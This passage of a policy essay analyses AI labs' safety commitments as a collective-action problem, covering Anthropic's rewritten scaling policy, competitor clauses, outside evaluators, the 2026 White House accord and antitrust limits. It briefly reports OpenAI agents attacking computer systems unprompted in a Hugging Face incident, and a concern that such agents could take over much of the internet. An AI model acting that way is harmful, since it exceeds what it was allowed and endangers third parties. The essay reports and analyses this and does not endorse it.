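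The October 2024 version had a much broader exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe. A single frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, could therefore trigger the exception by having weaker safeguards. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

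The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was firm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

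### What changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one lab paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models.

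Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The distillers gave up their advertising ban after Seagram broke it, whereas Anthropic withdrew a promise because it expected that keeping it might one day put the company at a disadvantage. An agreement can therefore weaken without any defection if members expect one.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so it did not itself defect. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The recommendations include security good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model's weights, which the old policy presented as a future commitment.

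Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy, replacing the threshold with a much higher one and turning the detailed explanation into a recommendation for the industry.

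The timing looks bad, though Anthropic did not hide the problem. It had already promised risk reports on models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day. It also wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. Still, if a company replaces a promise when it is close to having to keep it, rivals have little reason to rely on the next one.

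### Was Anthropic right to change it?

The case for the change is strongest where a safeguard is very burdensome and helps little unless others adopt it. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The ASL-3 safeguards seem to have been easy enough for Anthropic to apply whatever its rivals did, but the company doubted that later ones would be.

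Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the most demanding security standards are not possible at present. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND concluded that SL5, RAND's highest security level, would probably need help from the national security agencies. This problem is separate from competition, because a promise from rivals to build a safeguard does not make it possible if no company can build it. Competition does matter for the alternative, which is to stop until some company can.

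Anthropic's argument also fits some dangers better than others. A person who wants help with a biological weapon can go to the least careful lab, just as they can go to the least careful DNA supplier. But a rival's carelessness does not make Anthropic's models less likely to cause a disaster on their own.

Suppose a careless rival's model has a 5 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, and Anthropic's has the same chance without extra safeguards. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 per cent. Safeguards that cut Anthropic's own risk to 1 per cent would reduce that chance to about 6 per cent, even if the rival did nothing.

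If those safeguards did not exist yet and Anthropic stopped, only the rival's 5 per cent risk would remain. Stopping would be the worse choice only if the rival's risk then rose to nearly 10 per cent. That could happen if the rival depended heavily on Anthropic's safety research or on pressure from its example. So the disagreement is largely about how much a careful lab influences careless ones and how much of that influence would survive a pause, and nobody has measured either.

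Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about the rewrite at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because it was more honest.

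They also credit Anthropic with new kinds of openness. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report on its models, including some used only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress on them.

Williams and Freund worry mainly that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, and an actual pause would have shown everyone that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and then justifies going ahead will not have that effect. But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so losing the promise concerned them less than it did other critics.

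Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it released a model above a certain capability. These measures would be a small burden and would not let a rival get ahead. This seems to me the best objection to the rewritten policy, because the collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic left them out. Williams and Freund's verdict depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies respond.

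### Three scenarios

Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its rivals, in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic still listed this version, dated 8 July 2026, as the newest when it updated its policy page on 2 December. The promises cover three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then commits to do |
|---|---|---|
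| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay as needed until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
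| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Models reach the threshold if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and automated research is plausibly part of the reason. For example, if the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year.

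Neither promise to delay covers what may be the most likely case, in which competitors are close behind and at least one has weak safeguards. If Anthropic had five competitors with highly capable models and only four could show that they had contained the risk, the appendix would not require Anthropic to delay. This would be true even if the fifth had excellent safeguards but kept them secret, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor before the duty applies.

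Anthropic would still have to keep its existing protections and disclose what it was doing. If it thinks the industry's models pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, its report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how much the comparison influenced the decision, and describe what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

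Normally the chief executive and a senior staff member responsible for the policy approve the report. If the argument about rivals plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve it too. This makes it harder for an executive to use a rival as an excuse, but nobody outside the company's structure has to approve the report.

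The appendix sets a minimum. Some readers thought the wording was unclear after the February rewrite, so in April the company said explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a more demanding competitor clause. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. The company's leadership makes these decisions with advice from an internal safety group.

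OpenAI's policy requires its safeguards to stay stronger than the defector's, which limits how far standards can fall, but the defector still determines the limit. Suppose every lab's safeguards score 10 and one lab cuts its own to 3. Labs with a clause like OpenAI's could then lower theirs to just above 3, provided they judged that this added little risk. If the defector later cut its safeguards to 1, the others could lower theirs again on the same condition.

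Google DeepMind was vaguer in the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. It did not specify what a rival would have to do before Google lowered its safeguards, or promise to announce such a decision, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Google had used the exception.

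Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But both of these clauses predate the rewrite by at least several months, so they cannot have been a response to it. In one respect Anthropic was following Google, which had already called its safeguards recommendations for the industry. If more labs weaken their policies, it will be hard to separate Anthropic's influence from the competitive pressure they all face.

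### Starting high or starting low

Competitor clauses are a form of conditional cooperation, in which each party does its share as long as the others do theirs. They can support an agreement because a defector knows its rivals will respond. But their success depends heavily on what each lab does before it knows how the others will behave.

Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival's were weaker. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if the other labs do or if it has a clear lead.

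If every lab were perfectly informed and willing to cooperate, the two rules could lead to the same result, but in practice labs know rather little about one another. Suppose six labs all have strong safeguards, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being able to confirm any one rival's. A lab that starts with strong safeguards and relaxes them only on evidence of a defection will keep them, because nobody has defected. A lab that waits until it can confirm all five rivals' safeguards will succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Even with a 95 per cent chance of confirming each rival's, it would succeed only about 77 per cent of the time.

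If every lab starts with weak safeguards, there may also be nothing to confirm. Each would wait for evidence that the others had adopted stronger ones, and all six could wait indefinitely even though each was willing to join. Varian found the same trap in weakest-link safeguards. One lab has to go first, and under the old policy that lab was Anthropic.

Starting with strong safeguards also has a drawback, because a lab may not notice for some time that a rival is cheating, and it loses business in the meantime. Once it notices, a clause like Anthropic's from 2024 would let it relax its safeguards, and that might release the next lab from a similar promise. The old rule was therefore vulnerable to one visible defector, and the new one is vulnerable both to that and to ordinary secrecy.

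### How much can rivals see?

The definition of "highly capable" became relevant in practice on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

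Anthropic was still working out what meeting the threshold implied. If it expects to have a highly capable model very soon, its promises to delay depend mainly on its competitors, though the policy does not define "soon". Anthropic would find it hard to claim a clear lead, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that leading American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". The remaining scenario is that all competitors have strong safety measures, and Anthropic would need strong evidence about each of them.

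Anthropic's own case shows how hard that evidence is to get. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to the company's internal data that autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the required 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

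METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is sensible, but every lab shares it. Competition gives each lab a reason to make its promises conditional on its rivals' conduct, and also a reason to hide the evidence rivals would need to check whether it is keeping those promises.

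An outside evaluator can solve part of this problem. METR, for example, was free to publish its main conclusions about risk even where it could not publish the evidence. If the same evaluator had similar access to every frontier developer, it could tell each one whether the others had strong safeguards without revealing how those others train their models. The nuclear industry's institute does something similar with its grades, though utilities have fewer secrets to keep from one another.

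### A lab that slowed down alone

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals to slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic was prepared to extend it.

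The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented the waiting period as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI.

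In February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that any one company could slow down without help from regulators. Nine months later Anthropic slowed down without that help, although only for a limited time. If it is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay uses up about half that lead. It could probably accept this more easily than a pause of unknown length, which the old promise might have required. The delay is therefore good evidence that a leading lab can take a modest precaution alone, but it does little to show that Anthropic could have kept the old promise.

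The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the company to lose much business, though share prices can move for many reasons in a single day, and Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks.

Amodei hopes that such steps will put pressure on other labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel to his September call for the industry to slow down, describes how this works in recruitment. He says many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This would be one of Olson's selective incentives, since only a lab with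 the practice gets the recruits. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account, and a practice that wins recruits is probably less of a burden on a lab than one that delays a model.

Amodei also concedes that Anthropic's influence on other labs is greatest when it leads the field, and that leading speeds up everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a bad tradeoff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that rivals copy Anthropic's haste as well as its safety practices, and that those practices are still "woefully inadequate". Since Amodei accepts that a lab can also set an example from second place, Mowshowitz sees less reason for Anthropic to race for first. A six-week delay only partly addresses this objection, because Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly for fear that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

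Williams and Freund had argued that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei partly does this in his essay by proposing federal testing requirements and limits on the pace of development. Until such a law passes, rivals can continue development while Anthropic waits.

They also have to take its word that it waited, because nobody outside a lab can easily see when it starts to train a model, whereas any television viewer could see that Seagram was advertising whiskey. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as its employees. These evaluators could confirm a delay if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

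## Pledges to governments, from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

A lab can rewrite its own safety policy without asking its rivals, but a public promise that several labs make together to a government might be harder to drop. Labs made such promises, none of which carried a penalty, in 2023 and 2024, and again in September 2026, when six companies signed an accord with President Trump.

### The 2023 promises and who kept them

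Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting the models' weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and developing provenance marks. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

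In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal its weights. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept that part of the promise. Two researchers judged each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76 per cent. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises, and the whole team settled those cases together.

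OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 per cent). Apple scored lowest, with four (13 per cent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on provenance marks, but half of them made no image or audio models and received full credit for a promise that did not apply to them.

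The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. They also cannot show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged about 74 per cent, and the other ten companies about 40 per cent. The Forum publishes advice on keeping such promises, but this may not explain the gap, because its members are also six of the seven companies that signed first and are large developers for which most of the promises were relevant. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37 per cent, which suggests that signing early did not matter much by itself, though this is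 only one company.

Wang and colleagues consider the lack of monitoring the main flaw. The White House had no system for checking whether companies complied, and university researchers produced the first comprehensive scores two years later. Until then, a company could ignore most of the pledge without its rivals finding out. An unchecked pledge is unlikely to collapse as the distillers' ban did, because members don't see each other break it, but it may not protect anyone either.

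### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026, so at least four of the 16 still had none about a year after the deadline.

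The leading labs did not withdraw their own frameworks in response. They had little reason to, because most of the missing companies were too far behind to take much business from them. When Anthropic weakened its policy in 2026, it was worried about competitors at the frontier. The Seoul pledge therefore survived although several companies broke it, but it was undemanding, because each company chose its own thresholds for when a model became too dangerous.

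### Export controls and an unpublished rulebook

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a lab without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

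The system is officially voluntary. Trump ordered officials in June to develop a framework for testing advanced models, and on 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to it at the White House. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. During the review, the developer's staff may have only limited access to the model. The framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The administration does not plan to publish the framework.

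A lab that refuses to take part now risks government restrictions on its models. The six labs in the example needed this sort of penalty, because it can apply to one company without affecting the rest. But a lab cannot easily adjust its safeguards to avoid a penalty when it does not know the rules. An administration could also use an unpublished standard to punish a company it dislikes, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the reason was safety.

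People who otherwise disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Smaller labs feared that customers would prefer models that seemed to have the government's approval.

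A 30-day review can matter when labs are so close together. A lab three months ahead of a rival loses about a third of its lead if only it submits its model, but neither loses ground to the other if both submit. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, so their developers can gain on labs that take part.

### Rivals call for a slowdown

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest labs all called for slower AI development. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei published an essay in the morning, Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed that evening. Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown.

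Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

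He proposed that each lab first admit embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not insist on completing one step before starting another.

Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A lab can do that without falling far behind its rivals, but limiting its pace of development alone is much harder, which is why Amodei wanted the labs to agree on a limit.

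David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Anthropic partly met this challenge when it delayed training for six weeks that autumn. But Sacks had also argued that slowing down would let foreign rivals catch up, so doing so would not have satisfied him either.

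### An accord with four layers

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, technology executives met Trump for lunch at the White House and agreed on a more modest accord. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had thought of the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, recounts press reports that he circulated a draft before the lunch and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support.

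Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed. News reports call the one-page document both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
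2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and oversees the repairs.

None of these layers limited how fast a company could develop AI, although the leaders of four signatories had just asked for such a limit. The accord also had no timetable and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

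The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by having outside auditors check the company's controls. But the auditors report to the company's own board, so the public and rival labs may learn little. They check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A lab with weak controls could pass, much as a chemical company with modest pollution goals could pass an audit of its management system.

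### Dates for December and January

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six signatories and agreed on dates. The details are in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, and in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

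| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying |

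When Stan wrote on 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. No company had missed a deadline, because none had passed yet.

The dates make it easier to notice when a company cheats by not naming an auditor. If it has not named one by January, reporters can ask why. They will find it much harder to learn whether the auditor saw the important models or whether the company acted on the auditor's findings. Anthropic has a head start because it had already begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

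### How much one signatory could undo

The six signatories include all four of the biggest labs, so a small agreement covers much of the frontier. That concentration also makes each large signatory very important. If one of them cheated, the amount of protection left would depend on the danger in question.

Accidents caused by a company's own models are the most favourable case. Suppose each of the six companies has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, and good controls would halve it. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 11.4 per cent without the controls and 5.9 per cent with all six companies using them. If one company cheats, it is 6.8 per cent. The accord would then keep about five-sixths of its benefit, so the other companies should keep using the controls. The accord would lose more of its benefit if the company that cheated had the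 most dangerous models.

Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem. The other five companies still stop people who give up after one refusal, but determined attackers only need to find the company that cheats. They would probably find it quickly, since they can compare the models' answers and share what they learn.

A company that stayed in the accord but cut its controls to release models sooner would also put pressure on the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have written competitor clauses into their policies, so they might respond by relaxing some safeguards. But rivals would first need evidence of the cheating, and audit reports that go only to a company's board would not provide it.

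### Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller labs

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed the accord. They are therefore outsiders, though perhaps not defectors. Under the 2023 commitments, Microsoft scored 73 per cent and Amazon 67 per cent, while Nvidia, which did sign the accord, scored 50 per cent. If Microsoft and Amazon test and monitor their models about as carefully as the signatories do, they fit Lenox's description of loners.

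Microsoft did join another voluntary pledge that autumn. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. A company can evidently accept a general promise about safety and still refuse one that requires auditors, although Microsoft may have had other reasons for not signing the accord.

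A smaller American lab that stayed outside could initially do less damage, because it is unlikely to be the first to build a dangerous new capability. It might still attract people the big labs refuse. If it publishes its model's weights, users can remove the safeguards.

### Open-weight models from China

The most capable outsiders may be Chinese developers. Nolan writes that open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep "landing uncomfortably close to the American frontier". These models worry the US government most, yet its testing framework seems to leave them out.

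The size of the gap between American and Chinese models determines how long American safeguards can keep a dangerous capability from the public. Suppose an American lab builds the first model that can guide an amateur through a serious cyberattack and restricts access to that capability. If a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model six months later, the restriction has delayed public access by six months. Software companies could use that time to fix many of the weaknesses the model would exploit. Six months would help much less against a biological weapon, because new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer.

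Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. If American labs had an eight-month lead and worked at half speed while Chinese labs did not slow down, the American labs would lose half a month of their lead every month and have none left after 16 months. The lead would last longer if Chinese labs make part of their progress by copying American models, since they would have less to copy.

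This limit is a stronger objection to a long slowdown than to the accord's audits. An audit may take a lab a few weeks, and it makes that lab's own models safer whatever Chinese developers do. The existence of foreign developers outside the accord is therefore a poor reason for an American lab to abandon its controls against accidents.

In September, Musk suggested that American labs and three or four leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay. A hotline might stop one country from mistaking a runaway model for an attack, though it would not by itself make any company safer.

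### A standards body for AI

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a more permanent arrangement, a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, which nearly all American stockbrokers must join by law. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. The talks had begun before the September calls for a slowdown.

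Such a body could be the shared evaluator that labs need to confirm one another's safeguards without giving away trade secrets. Reproducing FINRA's power over its members would be harder, because a lab could leave a voluntary standards body and still sell its models the next day. The body could announce that the lab had left or failed a test, and some large customers might then refuse to buy, but many would probably keep using the best model available.

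Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants agreed ways of measuring safety, a channel for telling outsiders about failed tests, and a duty to fix what the testers find. A voluntary body could provide the first two, but the third probably needs a law, because a company could escape the duty by leaving the body.

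### What rivals may agree to do

American antitrust law restricts what competing labs can agree on. Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have fewer and older products to choose from, and a court might see the delay as an agreement to limit output.

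Good intentions might not protect labs from an antitrust claim. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on price bidding between members before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court ruled that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Labs that agreed to slow down would make a similar argument, though they could point to evidence of risk that the engineers did not have.

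Punishing a defector jointly is also legally risky. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of clothing makers that refused to supply shops selling copies of their designs. The guild thought the copying was wrong, but the Court would not let competitors enforce their own rules with a boycott. If five labs persuaded cloud companies to stop serving a sixth that had dropped its safeguards, they could face the same objection. A cloud company that decided alone to stop serving that lab would be much safer.

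A lab can hire auditors, admit evaluators or delay its own model, as Anthropic did, without running into this problem. Labs can usually also share information about dangers and develop common tests, provided they don't use the meetings to discuss prices or release dates. The accord calls for each signatory to set up its own controls, so it carries little antitrust risk. Avoiding that risk may be one reason it contains no limit on pace and no joint punishment.

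Whether the labs need an antitrust exemption is disputed. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further, calling the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

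Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because they were partly talking about different measures. A lab does not need an exemption to improve its own safety, and it can't use the lack of one as an excuse for doing nothing. A binding agreement among rivals to slow down probably does need legal protection. But a broad exemption would be dangerous because the few companies that lead the market could use it to protect their profits, for example by delaying a cheaper model and calling the delay a precaution.

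Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by setting the limit itself. Companies that obey the same legal speed limit have not made an agreement with one another, so they would not need permission to collude. The government could also punish a company that broke the limit, which its rivals may not do.

### The argument over the accord

Supporters of the accord think companies understand their models better than a regulator would. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex systems, and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who used AI to do harm. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves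 questions unanswered.

The accord was also quick. Zuckerberg went from an idea to six signatures in about a week, and the first deadlines fall three months after the signing. Congress rarely works at that speed, and the dangers Amodei described were only six to twelve months away. Companies that already have auditors and safety teams when a law eventually passes should find it easier to obey.

Signatories and officials disagreed about what should come next. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, and its text mentions possible future laws. But Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If politicians believe the accord has dealt with the problem, they may delay the regulation that would make it enforceable. King similarly worried that regulators might trust the chemical companies'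 code more than it deserved.

Critics doubt that companies in a race will police themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race can reduce the danger. In a September poll, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

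The most damaging evidence against self-policing came out on the day of the signing. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored its employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. An internal safety team, the accord's second layer, would not have helped much if executives could overrule it. An outside auditor and a board committee would make a warning harder to ignore, but at Peach Bottom the company's board and an outside inspectorate both knew of serious problems for more than a year before the regulator shut the plant.

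Trump may also be reluctant to press the companies. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports the president. The donation does not show that Trump would protect OpenAI, but a promise that depends on his displeasure is less reliable if he is unwilling to show it.

Lawsuits may be a more dependable threat. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" because of its products. Damages fall on the company that caused the harm, unlike a rule that burdens the whole industry. They could also reach companies that never signed the accord. But nobody yet knows how courts will apply existing law to an AI agent that acts without instructions, so labs can't tell how much care would protect them.

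### Bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would back the labs' promises with regulation, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What it would add |
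|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards in its revised form |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside labs, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

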